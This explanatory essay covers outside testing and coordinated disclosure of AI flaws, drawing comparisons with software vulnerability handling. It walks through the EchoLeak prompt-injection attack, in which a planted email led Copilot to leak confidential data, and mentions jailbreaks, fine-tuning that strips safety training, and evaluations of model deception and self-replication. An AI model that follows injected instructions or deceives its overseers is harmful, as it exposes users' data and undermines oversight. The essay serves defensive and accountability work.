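# Third-party testing and vulnerability disclosure as oversight of AI systems

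## What outside testing is, and how software security handles reported flaws

In outside testing, people or organizations that belong to neither the developer nor a government agency examine AI systems for flaws. A flaw is any behavior or weakness that can cause harm or that breaks the developer's stated rules, with or without an attacker. For example, a chatbot has a flaw if it encourages a distressed user to starve herself, or if a stranger can trick it into handing over another customer's records. Software security uses a narrower term, "vulnerability", for a flaw that an attacker can exploit to break a security boundary, which covers only the second example.

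Two attacks on language models, the systems behind chatbots, come up often in this work. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model do what its developer trained or configured it to refuse. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text in material that an AI system reads, such as a web page or an email, and the system follows the text as an instruction.

### Who tests from outside

Developers, who know their systems best, test them before release. Rumman Chowdhury of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence objected at an October 2024 workshop that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to Ruth Appel's account on Freedom to Tinker, a Princeton blog. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute also test models, and they have public authority to do so. Outside testers lack that authority and usually have no right of access.

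Companies often categorize outside testing differently. At the same workshop, Lama Ahmad of OpenAI described three forms: recruiting external experts for red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses), specialist assessments, which she said include partnerships with government institutes, and support for independent research. In each of these, the company helps choose its partner. None of them covers researchers who come across a flaw uninvited, and much of the argument over outside testing is about these researchers.

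Academics and independent security researchers do much of the outside testing, and the independent researchers may be professionals or students working in their spare time. Commercial firms sell testing as a service. Nonprofits in the field include Apollo Research, known for testing whether models deceive, Transluce, which builds tools for examining models, and METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). TIME reported in March 2024 that METR's founder, Beth Barnes, left OpenAI in 2022 partly because she thought a neutral third party should develop such tests and partly because she expected to argue for safety more effectively from outside. Her group first examined whether a model could copy itself across the internet and support itself there. By March 2024 it had worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and the British government.

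Some outside testers sign contracts with the developer. These include embedded evaluators, who work on the developer's premises and in its systems. A contract may give the developer a redaction right, which lets it have passages removed from the tester's report before publication. Testers without a contract are free to publish but run a legal risk. A company can reduce that risk by offering a safe harbor, which is a promise not to sue, report or ban people who test in good faith within stated rules.

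### One software flaw, from report to publication

When an outsider finds a flaw, AI companies increasingly use coordinated disclosure, a procedure from software security. The finder first reports the flaw privately, to give those who can fix it time to do so before the public learns of it. A flaw in curl, a free program and code library for moving data over networks, is a routine example.

In February 2020 curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, rewrote the code that connects through a SOCKS5 proxy, a server that relays traffic between a user and a website. The proxy accepts website names of up to 255 bytes, so curl was supposed to look up the address itself if a name was longer. But the new code stored that decision in a variable that it reset every time the function ran. When the proxy answered slowly, the function ran again, the decision was lost, and curl copied the entire name (up to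 65,535 bytes) into a block of memory that by default held about 16,000. The excess overwrote neighboring memory, which an attacker might use to crash the program or conceivably to run their own code. In *How I made a heap overflow in curl* (2023), Stenberg writes that the flaw went unnoticed for 1,315 days in software with more than twenty billion installations. The project had repeatedly run several automated code checkers, but none caught it.

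Jay Satiro reported the flaw on September 30, 2023, through HackerOne, a commercial platform that passes reports to the organizations responsible. His report, later published under his user name as raysatiro's *CVE-2023-38545* (2023), is a good model because a maintainer could check all of it without having to trust him. Satiro listed the four conditions an attack needs, traced the bug through the code, gave commands that reproduce the crash, attached a patch and described the worst outcome he thought possible.

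The next step is triage, the sorting of incoming reports by validity, severity and urgency. The curl project rated this one "High". Many organizations also use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which turns a set of short answers (how an attacker reaches the flaw, how hard the attack is, what it can damage) into a number from 0 to 10. The answers are matters of judgment. Cybersecurity Help's *Heap-based buffer overflow in cURL* (2023), an entry in an outside database, codes the flaw as a local attack of low complexity with no special preconditions. However, the accompanying text describes a remote attacker, and Satiro had listed four conditions.

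The project then had to warn the companies that ship curl inside their own products without alerting everyone else. On October 3 it wrote to a closed mailing list for distributors of Linux, the free operating system. *CVE-2023-38545 curl* (2023), the ticket for the flaw at Red Hat, one of those distributors, dates from the same day. The identifier in its title comes from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue that gives each vulnerability a single name so that people can be sure they mean the same bug. The agreed period between the private report and publication is called the embargo. A publicly visible Red Hat patch revealed the flaw a few hours before this embargo was due to end, and according to Stenberg those responsible apologized.

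On October 11, eleven days after the report, the project released version 8.4.0 together with the official advisory, curl's *CVE-2023-38545* (2023). Satiro received $4,660, at that point the largest sum anyone had earned from curl's bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for valid reports within a stated scope. Another $1,165 went to the curl project.

The repaired program returns an error when a name is too long, and the project added a permanent automated test for the case. The remaining step is a retest, in which the original tester or another outsider repeats the test after a claimed fix. Anyone can do this here by running Satiro's published commands against the new version. After publication, another researcher, RyotaK, told the project that an attacker could abuse an overlong name even where the memory block was large enough, by hiding a destination and their own data inside the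 name. Since version 8.4.0 rejects all such names, the fix appears to prevent this attack as well. Retesting an AI system is harder, partly because a model can answer the same input differently on two occasions.

A software fix protects only those who install it. This problem is worse for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because the developer cannot recall released copies and users don't have to replace theirs with a safer version.

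Two international standards describe the procedure in general terms. ISO/IEC 29147 covers how an organization receives reports and publishes advisories, and ISO/IEC 30111 covers how it verifies and repairs flaws internally. When a flaw affects the products of many companies, the finder may turn to a coordinator, which passes the report to every affected company and arranges a common timetable. The best-known coordinator is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. The curl project handled reports through a mailing list.

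### Why software companies came to accept reports

In the 1990s, many researchers practiced full disclosure, publishing vulnerabilities openly, often on mailing lists such as Bugtraq. They argued that companies would not fix insecure software until somebody embarrassed them. The companies replied that publication helped attackers, especially when a flaw was hard to fix. Albert recounts in *Everything Old Is New Again* how coordinated disclosure emerged as the compromise, with researchers staying silent for a period to give companies time to prepare a patch. Publishing findings openly had also earned researchers some standing. Goerzen and Coleman, in *Wearing Many Hats*, trace how hackers of that decade used the negotiation over full disclosure to establish themselves as employable security experts.

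Companies also made legal threats against researchers who found flaws. In 2002 Hewlett-Packard threatened the research group SNOsoft under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US copyright law, over a vulnerability the group had found in HP's Tru64 operating system. HP warned of fines of up to $500,000 and up to five years in prison. SNOsoft went to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, and published HP's threatening letter, which HP withdrew after an outcry, according to Netragard's *Responsible vs Irresponsible Disclosure*. Nearly a decade later, *The Hacker's Aegis* (Bambauer and Day, 2011) found that researchers still often faced threats based on intellectual property law if they told anyone other than the vendor about a flaw.

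Payment spread slowly. Netscape offered $500 per bug in 1995, but few companies followed until Google offered $1,337 in 2010 for flaws in its Chrome browser. Katie Moussouris, who launched Microsoft's first bounties, recalls on the website of her firm Luta Security that about three years before that launch, Microsoft executives had vowed never to pay. One reason was that Microsoft already received several hundred thousand bug reports a year for free. But people who found bugs were gaining other buyers. A participant in Decipher's oral history *Lawyers, Bugs, and Money* describes how the security firm iDefense began to buy vulnerabilities from people who had made a name on Bugtraq.

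These accounts come largely from researchers and people sympathetic to them, and none measures how much each pressure mattered, but they are consistent with one another. A company that ignored a report risked having it published on a mailing list, and one that threatened the finder risked a scandal. A finder who was ignored could also sell the flaw to someone else. Companies had less to lose by accepting the report and asking the finder to keep it private for a few weeks.

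The settlement has drawbacks for researchers. A few platforms, chiefly HackerOne and Bugcrowd, now act as intermediaries between the people who find flaws and the companies. *Bug Bounties For Algorithmic Harms?*, a 2022 study by Kenway, François and colleagues for the Algorithmic Justice League, found that the platforms typically grant the company a right of non-disclosure and that their business models lead them to favor the paying client in disclosure decisions. Researchers who test without an invitation can still violate vaguely worded computer crime laws, a risk that the National Governors Association's *Crowdsourcing Cybersecurity 101* describes for state officials.

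AI companies now face a similar request, but with fewer established practices for handling it. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, began his career as a penetration tester, someone companies hire to break into their systems. He told the October 2024 workshop that penetration testing had rules about whom to inform of a flaw and when, but that with AI his routine was to write a paper and post it online. He pointed out that it is unclear whom to notify about a flaw in a model that a hundred other businesses have built into their products.

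It is also unclear whether the pressures that worked in software security will work for AI. A stolen database costs the company that lost it, but biased or harmful output may cost the company little because other people bear the damage. Vice's *We Need Bug Bounties for Bad Algorithms* concluded that a market for reports of such flaws would take years to grow, until law and society made a "bias bug" as expensive as a massive data breach.

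### How AI companies took the practice over

In 2021, Twitter ran an early bounty program for reports of bias in the algorithm that cropped pictures in users' feeds. Kenway and colleagues used this pilot as a case study, alongside schemes in which Google and Facebook paid for reports of data abuse. They saw promise in the idea but doubted that a bounty achieves much alone, because the company also needs staff and procedures to assess reports of harm and act on them. A program built for hackers also tends to leave out people without technical training, including advocates for the communities that an algorithm harms.

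OpenAI opened a bug bounty in April 2023. That July, seven companies, including OpenAI, agreed to the voluntary commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). In the first commitment, they promised internal and external red-teaming. In the fourth, they acknowledged that weaknesses may survive even robust red-teaming. They promised either to set up "bounty systems, contests, or prizes" for outsiders who responsibly disclose weaknesses, "such as unsafe behaviors", after release, or to include AI systems in their existing bug bounties. The pledge did not include a safe harbor, a deadline for fixes or a right to publish, and at first it applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024.

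In August 2023, at the DEF CON hacker convention in Las Vegas, more than 2,000 visitors tried to make chatbots from eight companies misbehave. This Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge let the public take part in testing, but the organizers and companies set the terms and timing. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies, including Zhipu AI of China and Samsung, signed a further set of promises. ETO AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces their pledge to "incentivize third-party discovery and reporting of issues and vulnerabilities", which again does not specify how they would do so.

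Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examined whether companies had kept the earlier pledge. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 signatories on documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each item independently, agreed in about 76 percent of cases and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. Two indicators covered third-party reporting: whether the company had established bounties, contests or prizes, and whether its existing bug bounty included AI systems.

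| Score on third-party reporting | Companies |
|---|---|
| 100% | Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| 50% | Adobe, Amazon, Google, Inflection, Meta |
| 0% | Apple, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI |

The companies averaged 34.4 percent on this commitment, the second lowest of the eight commitments in the text of the study. A zero means that the researchers found insufficient public evidence, so a company may have acted without disclosing it. That would be a fair excuse for the protection of model parameters, but it is a weak one here because, as Wang and colleagues observe, a company that wants reports has every reason to advertise its bounty. Salesforce advertised a bounty but did not state that it covered AI.

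The scoring is stricter than the pledge. The signatories promised either a new bounty or the extension of an old one, but the study awards full marks only for both. By the pledge's wording, the five companies that scored 50 percent kept their promise, which brings the number that did so to eight out of 16. The scoring is also lenient about scope, since a program earns its point whatever it leaves out. The critic Zach Stein-Perlman complained in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* that a bounty can arguably satisfy the commitment while excluding many issues with models. According to the same article, the programs of Google, Microsoft and Meta did not pay for jailbreaks or for showing that a model would help with misuse.

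## How AI flaws differ from software bugs

The curl repair went smoothly because the flaw met eight conditions. The defect had a location in the code, and it reproduced on demand. It violated a specification that nobody disputed. One project owned the code, its patch removed the defect, and users could update their installed copies. The report was less dangerous than the flaw, since it lost most of its value to attackers once people had updated. The flaw was also unlikely to hurt anyone unless an attacker exploited it. The disclosure procedure relies on these conditions. AI flaws meet only some of them, depending largely on whether the flaw is in the model itself or in the ordinary software around it.

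### Locating and reproducing a flaw

Jay Satiro could name the variable that curl reset by mistake. When a chatbot gives dangerous advice, no single parameter holds the rule it broke, because training adjusts billions of parameters together. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee point out in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) that repairing the behavior may mean retraining the model, changing its architecture or redefining its purpose. Rumman Chowdhury told the October 2024 workshop that both the harm and the mechanism behind it are difficult to pin down in AI, according to Freedom to Tinker. A developer who does not know the mechanism cannot tell whether a fix is complete.

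But a chatbot also has parts outside the model, including a system prompt (instructions that the company places before every conversation), filters that screen inputs and outputs, and code that fetches documents or decides which model answers. Flaws in these parts can be traced to a specific place. On three occasions in 2025, X users encountered a version of the chatbot Grok with an altered system prompt. Two of these incidents were blamed on rogue employees and one on a bad update. Someone with access to the prompt could find the offending lines, but an outside tester usually sees only the chatbot's answers.

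Those answers vary, partly by design. At each step the model gives every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) a score z, and the system draws a token at random with the probability

P(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where T, the temperature, is a setting. A high T gives unlikely tokens more of a chance. As T approaches zero, the token with the highest score wins every time.

Even at temperature zero, identical requests can produce different answers. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds up numbers. Because computers round as they add, a different order gives slightly different scores, which can change the token chosen when two are nearly tied. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) credits this explanation to He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company. The variation is avoidable.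 According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the same company obtained identical outputs in 1,000 runs of a small model, but throughput fell by about 61.5 percent. An outside tester does not decide how a developer runs its servers, and a company with paying customers has little reason to give up that much capacity.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how much such variation affects refusals. Larsen put 876 harmful requests to four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, 20 times each, using four temperatures and five random seeds (numbers that fix the random draws). Another model gave each answer a verdict of refusal, partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model tested, the verdict changed at least once for 18 to 28 percent of the requests. At temperature zero it still changed for 5 to 12 percent, although some of those changes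 came from inconsistent judging. For Llama 3.1 8B, one of the four models, the verdict on a single answer matched the verdict from repeated sampling 92.5 percent of the time.

These models are smaller and older than today's leading systems, so the percentages may not carry over. Whatever the exact figures, a developer triaging a report has not refuted it by trying the prompt once and getting a refusal, because a single attempt has a 90% chance of missing a flaw that appears in one answer out of ten.

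An AI system may also have changed between the time someone reports a flaw and the time someone checks it. Software companies give each release a version number, and customers choose when to adopt it. But the provider of a hosted model can change the model while customers keep calling the same address, as *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes. DeepSeek used the model name deepseek-chat for ten successive releases over 19 months.

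That example comes from *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), which examines what nine providers disclose about changes to their models. All nine offer dated or otherwise versioned model names, and seven publish quantitative safety results. But none gives outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering a request is the one the company evaluated. Anthropic came closest, by naming a fixed version in its evaluation documents. Seven of the nine also run a consumer chatbot, and none of those seven discloses which dated version the chatbot uses. One author scored the companies from public documents and standard access, and the other checked the evidence. The results therefore measure disclosure and cannot show how often models change in secret.

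Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, looked directly for changes in deployed AI systems. Some services return, along with each token, the probabilities the model gave to the leading candidates. These probabilities vary from one request to the next, but their averages should stay the same unless the system changes. The researchers queried 189 endpoints (addresses at which a company serves a model) every hour for more than four months and found 37 likely changes, 34 of them in open-weight models served by hosting companies. Hourly checks of one model cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1 prices. The method cannot tell a change of model from a change of hardware, and it works only where the service returns probabilities. On OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, 23 percent of the reachable endpoints returned them.

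The provider of any hosted service can change it without announcing the change. An online bank, for example, can rewrite its website overnight. Cattell and colleagues observe that CVE identifiers for hosted software are rare. Reporting a flaw in a hosted model is much like reporting one in a website, because after the repair nobody outside the company can reproduce the flaw or prove that it existed.

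### Deciding whether the behavior is wrong

The curl developers did not dispute that a program shouldn't overwrite neighboring memory, but an AI developer may reply that the reported behavior is intended, or that it is a mistake within the expected range. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a spam filter. Users expect it to miss some messages, so a report about one missed message is of little use, and even thousands of reports may lead only to more training data. But an easy method for getting any message past the filter is worth reporting. Developers would also find some outputs unacceptable even once. Most reports fall between these cases, and somebody has to judge each one.

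Bias is especially hard to judge because the evidence is statistical. Suppose a tester submits fifty prompts for which an image generator drew only male doctors. The developer can object that the tester picked those prompts selectively and that a fair sample would look different. The objection may be correct, but a developer trying to hide a real problem could also raise it, and often only the developer has the data to settle it. Cattell and colleagues worry both about accepting skewed reports, which damages trust in a system that works, and about rejecting sound ones, which leaves the problem in place.

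People also disagree about what counts as harm, and this disagreement is reflected in how models behave. In Larsen's experiment, models were by far the least consistent on requests for copyrighted text. For 89 percent of these requests, fewer than 16 of the 20 answers agreed, while no request about self-harm fell below that threshold. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword, so the categories are rough, but it is plausible that, as the proposed explanation holds, models refuse less consistently when it is unclear whether a request is harmful. Two models judging the same answers agreed on only 89.1 percent of them, or 0.62 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The reports that are hardest to reproduce may therefore also be the ones that testers and developers are least likely to interpret the same way.

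A developer's published rules settle only part of the dispute. Abraham and Bucknall found that all nine providers write their content policies for the service as a whole. An outsider therefore cannot determine which revision of the policy applied to the model version that the company evaluated.

### Who can fix it, and whether the fix lasts

Many companies shipped curl, but one project owned the faulty code. AI flaws often have no single owner, because an attack built against one developer's model may work on another's. This is probably largely because developers train similar kinds of models on overlapping data with similar methods. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used open-weight models to construct attack text and found that it also worked on commercial chatbots from several companies, with widely varying success. No company had copied a faulty component from another, and a fix at one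 left the rest exposed.

Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and found little evidence that AI developers pass reports on to competitors. Other researchers had asked the team several times where to report flaws that affected more than one developer. The answer was often to fill in several forms, each with its own definitions and questions.

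A model offered under the same name can also show a flaw at one hosting company and not at another. Microsoft's Azure applies a content filter to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own service does not. Hosts may also run a model at lower numerical precision to save money, which can change its behavior. Only one of the seven hosts that Abraham and Bucknall examined discloses the precision it uses. Longpre and colleagues report that developers need to know the model's version and how the tester accessed it, but most reporting forms have a specific field only for the model's name.

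Even when the responsible company acts, it may not be able to remove the flaw completely. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains why by comparing the two attacks. In SQL injection, a visitor types database commands into a field on a web page, and the database executes them. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. A language model receives the developer's instructions and a stranger's email as one sequence of tokens and predicts what comes next, with no internal boundary between the two for a programmer to enforce.

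Developers can mark outside text as data, filter out known attack phrases, or train a model to prioritize instructions from the right source. Each measure makes attacks harder, but an attacker can always rephrase. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated and recommends limiting the damage instead. For example, a model that reads a stranger's email should have no more privileges than the stranger. Retraining is also risky because a flaw that is absent from one version of a model can reappear in the next.

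When a fix exists, the provider of a hosted AI system can distribute it better than curl's developers could, because updating the servers gives every user the new version at once. Fixes for open-weight models are much harder to distribute than curl's. A safer release is a different model rather than a patch, and it may behave differently on tasks unrelated to the flaw, so a business that has tested and tuned the old model has a reason to keep it.

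Old versions of closed models can also remain available after their developers retire them. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on April 20, 2026, but Amazon's hosting service, AWS Bedrock, listed it until September 10. According to Abraham and Bucknall, Bedrock also kept serving a model from the Canadian developer Cohere for eleven months after Cohere retired it.

### Hazardous reports and harm without an attacker

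Some AI vulnerability reports, unlike Satiro's, remain dangerous even after everyone has the fix. If a model has written working instructions for making a weapon, the transcript is hazardous even if the model later refuses to write them. A jailbreak that works on several companies' models stays useful to attackers until all of those companies have responded.

Some evidence of AI flaws is illegal to hold. When an image generator produces sexual material involving children, a tester may commit a crime by keeping the picture or attaching it to a report. According to Longpre and colleagues, only one of the 12 reporting systems, the AI Incident Database, offers guidance on this. Their own system, FLARE-AI, begins with a question about such material and directs anyone who answers yes to the appropriate authorities instead of accepting a submission. Most AI reports raise no such difficulty. A transcript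 of biased or false answers may embarrass the developer, but it doesn't help an attacker.

The term "vulnerability" implies the last assumption, that harm needs an attacker. The CVE program also requires damage to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component. Many well-known AI failures do not fit these criteria. In 2015 Google apologized for racist labels its Photos app had put on pictures, and in 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported racial bias in COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will offend again. Both systems were in normal use. Cattell and colleagues cite these cases to show that such problems typically come to light through the press, lawsuits or public complaints, after people have been harmed.

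Conventional software can also injure people without an attacker, as when a medical device delivers the wrong dose. Safety engineers and regulators deal with those failures, and security reporting channels were never meant for them. AI companies are still working out a similar division of responsibility. Google's bounty program defines four categories of prompt attack and accepts three, sending reports of content violations elsewhere. Longpre and colleagues found that developers often have two or three reporting addresses and that even experienced researchers struggle to tell which one to use.

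### Where the comparison with software holds

Many AI flaws occur in products that handle private data, and for these the procedure for software bugs can work almost unchanged. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a way to steal information from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their emails and files. They named the attack EchoLeak, and Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct it in *EchoLeak*. The attacker sends an employee an email containing instructions disguised as normal business text. When the employee later asks Copilot a question, the assistant retrieves the email together with internal documents and follows the planted instructions. It then puts confidential data into its answer in a form that makes the employee's application send the data to the attacker, without the employee having to click on anything.

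EchoLeak was a vulnerability in the narrow sense. It let an outsider obtain data across a boundary that Microsoft was supposed to protect, so nobody needed to debate what Copilot was for. Aim Security reported the flaw privately to Microsoft, which owned the product and repaired it on its servers in May. The details became public on June 11. Customers did not have to do anything, and Microsoft said it had no evidence that attackers had used the method.

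The flaw received the identifier CVE-2025-32711. Its record, as reproduced by the database GCVE (2025), is labelled "Exclusively Hosted Service", so the catalogue can include an AI product that nobody installs. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives a severity of 9.3, or "critical", but the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5, or "high", according to Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). The lower score reflects a judgment that the attack affects only confidentiality and does not reach beyond the vulnerable component. Scorers also disagree in this way about conventional vulnerabilities, as the curl case showed.

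Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection used to extract data from a production AI system. Researchers carried out the extraction as a demonstration, and closely related flaws had been found earlier. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes one in the same product that was found in February 2024 and that Microsoft fixed that July. It worked similarly but required the user to click a link. Amazon fixed a related problem in its assistant Q for Business by no longer displaying links.

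After EchoLeak, Microsoft reportedly began stripping certain links and images from incoming messages and let customers restrict Copilot's use of outside email. These measures block particular routes of attack, but the model still cannot reliably separate instructions from the text it reads. stack.watch's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025) records another Copilot injection flaw that disclosed information, in October 2025. Coordinated disclosure can therefore deal with individual attacks even when the underlying weakness remains.

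Security teams have faced this situation before. Spectre, a group of processor flaws that researchers made public in January 2018, affects chips from Intel, AMD and Arm. To save time, a processor predicts which instructions will come next and starts running them early. It discards the results of a wrong prediction, but traces remain in its fast memory, and an attacker can use them to infer secrets. Much of a processor's speed depends on this prediction, so the manufacturers could not simply switch it off. They and the makers of operating systems and browsers added countermeasures, some of which slow computers down, and researchers have continued to find new variants. Spectre still went through coordinated disclosure, in which the researchers told the manufacturers months in advance and the companies prepared under an embargo. The flaws also have CVE identifiers.

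Spectre was easier to handle than most AI flaws in two respects. A processor is supposed to prevent one program from reading another's secrets, so there was little argument over whether the behavior was wrong, and researchers could explain exactly how it came about. The case still shows that disclosure can work when a flaw affects many companies and cannot be fully repaired. Disputes over what a system is supposed to do and harm that occurs without an attacker are more serious obstacles, because they can lead a company to reject a report before anyone attempts a repair.

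### "Flaw" or "vulnerability"

Early proposals kept to the narrower category of vulnerabilities. *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems*, a Stanford working paper, recommended applying existing disclosure policies to AI. The dangers it listed were intentional attacks, such as corrupting a model's training data or copying the model. In the 2021 slides *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems*, Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute asked what would happen if machine learning flaws received CVE identifiers. Three years later, Cattell and colleagues named only two such identifiers for machine learning systems. A way to bypass Cylance's malware detector received a public note from CERT/CC but no identifier.

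They propose a separate procedure for reporting flaws, a wider category that they define as "any unexpected model behavior" outside the intent and scope of the model's design. The developer sets out both in an extended model card, which supplies the missing specification by describing the model's purpose and known limits. If the card states that images will be free of demographic bias, a tester can report biased images as a violation, whether or not anyone attacked the model. A report contains sample inputs, the outputs the model should not have produced and an argument that they contradict the card. If the developer rejects the report, the tester can appeal to an independent panel, which may examine confidential data that the developer would not show the tester. Once a report is accepted, the disclosure system stores the samples and automatically repeats the test on later versions of the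 model.

The weak point is that the developer writes the card. The French company Mistral released a base model for others to build on, with a card so sparse that testers had little to cite. Cattell and colleagues concede that such a card is inadequate for their procedure and propose that any use that becomes common should be in scope, even if the developer never planned for it. Longpre and colleagues avoid the problem by defining a flaw as something that allows someone to violate an "explicit or implicit policy". This definition protects testers from evasive documentation but can lead to arguments over what the implicit policy was.

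A wide category may also overwhelm triage. A popular chatbot produces far more disappointing answers than any program produces security holes, and staff reading complaints about tone may reach a report of a data leak too late. Cattell and colleagues lend this objection some support by observing that models are expected to make mistakes and that single errors are seldom worth reporting. They would filter such reports by requiring sound statistical evidence, which would reduce the volume but make reporting harder for people without technical training.

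Longpre and colleagues designed a system that accepts reports of every kind of flaw and sorts them on submission. Besides the question about illegal material, the form includes questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intent could use it. The answers determine which further questions appear and where the report can go, and only six fields are compulsory. This separates a possible attack from an ordinary bad answer within seconds, but someone still has to check whether the report is true and how serious it is. They consulted 49 experts while designing the system but leave its effect on triage to future research, so the objection remains plausible but untested.

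The argument for accepting only vulnerability reports is strongest when all reports share a single queue, where a report of a rude answer can delay the response to a leak of customer records. A developer can avoid that by accepting a broad range of flaw reports and giving vulnerabilities a faster route. Refusing all other reports would shorten the queue, but people would still encounter the harmful behavior and would have one less place to report it. People already post many jailbreaks directly to social media.

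The table sets out how far each assumption fails for AI and where it still holds.

| Assumption | How far it fails for AI | AI flaws it still fits |
|---|---|---|
| The defect has a location in the code | Largely, for behavior learned in training | Errors in system prompts, filters and surrounding software |
| It reproduces on demand | Partly: answers vary, and hosted models change without notice | Attacks that succeed nearly every time; flaws in a fixed open-weight copy under controlled settings |
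| There is a specification to violate | Largely, for bias and disputed content | Data leaks, unauthorized actions, breaches of a precise published promise |
| One vendor owns it | Often: attacks transfer between models, and hosts alter what they serve | Flaws specific to one company's product |
| A patch removes it | Largely, for prompt injection and jailbreaks as classes | A particular attack route; a faulty filter or setting |
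| Users can update their copies | Almost entirely for released open weights; hosted systems do better than installed software | Flaws in models that only the developer serves |
| The report is less dangerous than the flaw | Only where the evidence is hazardous or illegal, or the attack still works elsewhere | Biased or false answers; product vulnerabilities after the fix |
| Harm needs an attacker | Entirely, for biased or harmful output in ordinary use | Prompt injection, data theft, jailbreaks used to obtain dangerous help |

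## Choosing the access a test needs

A tester who wants to show that a chatbot gives dangerous advice needs an account and a transcript. Showing that the model behind it could not help anyone build a weapon takes much deeper access, because the tester would have to rule out every way of getting that help. It makes sense for testers to decide what they want to show before asking the company for access.

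A single reproducible example proves that a flaw exists. Proving that a flaw is absent is harder, and testers can put a limit on the failure rate only if they make an assumption about how prompts are chosen. Suppose a tester sends n prompts, drawn at random from those that real users send, and sees no failures. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5 percent gives p ≈ 3/n, so after 1,000 prompts without a failure, the tester can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3 percent. For a service that receives a million prompts a day, that still allows up to 3,000 failures daily. The limit also does not apply to attackers, because they search for a prompt that works instead of drawing prompts at random.

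### From the public product to the company's files

The table lists six kinds of access and what a tester can conclude from each.

| Access | If the tester finds the flaw | If the tester finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | Users can run into it now | The prompts tried did not trigger it, whether because of a filter, a refusal or inability |
| Programming interface, safeguards on | A known version of the model has it despite its safeguards | As above, but for many more prompts |
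| Programming interface, safeguards off | The model is capable of the behavior, though the safeguards may keep users from reaching it | The model lacks the capability, or the tester failed to draw it out |
| Raw reasoning text and training checkpoints | The tester can see how an answer came about, or when in training a behavior appeared | Weak evidence, since the reasoning text may be incomplete |
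| Weights | The model contains the capability or tendency, though ordinary users may have no way to bring it out | The best evidence of absence that testing can give, within the limits of young methods |
| Internal documents and staff interviews | The company's account is wrong or incomplete | The records and people consulted agree with the company's account |

Any customer can test the public product, but only after release. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) examines what companies let outsiders do when they test for abilities such as assisting with biological weapons or cyberattacks. It notes that a released product's safeguards can hide what the model is able to do, and that request limits may leave too few answers for sound statistics.

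An application programming interface (API) lets testers send prompts from their own software, which makes it practical to send thousands of them. Testers can usually also choose a dated version of the model. But a company's app adds a system prompt and other layers, so a flaw found through the API may not occur in the app.

Companies can switch off safeguards by disabling the filters around the model or by supplying a "helpful-only" version that was never trained to refuse. This helps testers because a refusal does not show whether the model could have answered, and a later jailbreak may remove the refusal. Running the same prompts with and without safeguards also shows how much difference the safeguards make.

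Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. The raw text of this reasoning helps a tester distinguish a refusal from a real failure and sometimes reveals an intention to deceive. A tester can also compare checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training, to find out when a behavior appeared and whether later training removed it.

Some APIs return token probabilities, which save testers a great deal of sampling. An answer that a model gives with probability 0.001 turns up on average once in 1,000 attempts, but a single request can show that probability if the answer is one token long. Other APIs allow fine-tuning, in which testers continue the model's training on examples they choose. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) cites several experiments in which a small number of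 harmful examples undid almost all of a language model's safety training. If a model still cannot do something dangerous after a tester has trained it to try, that is better evidence that it is unable to than any number of refusals.

With the weights (the model's parameters), a tester can calculate how a small change to the input would alter the output, and use these gradients to guide the search for an attack. A tester can also examine activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor checking whether a model panders to its users' politics. The auditor can pose as a conservative and then as a liberal, but unremarkable answers prove little. With the activations, the auditor can train a small classifier to tell which politics the user stated. If no classifier succeeds, the model has probably not retained the information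 and cannot adapt to it. If one succeeds, as seems likely with a capable model, the auditor still doesn't know whether the model panders, because a model can represent a user's politics without acting on them.

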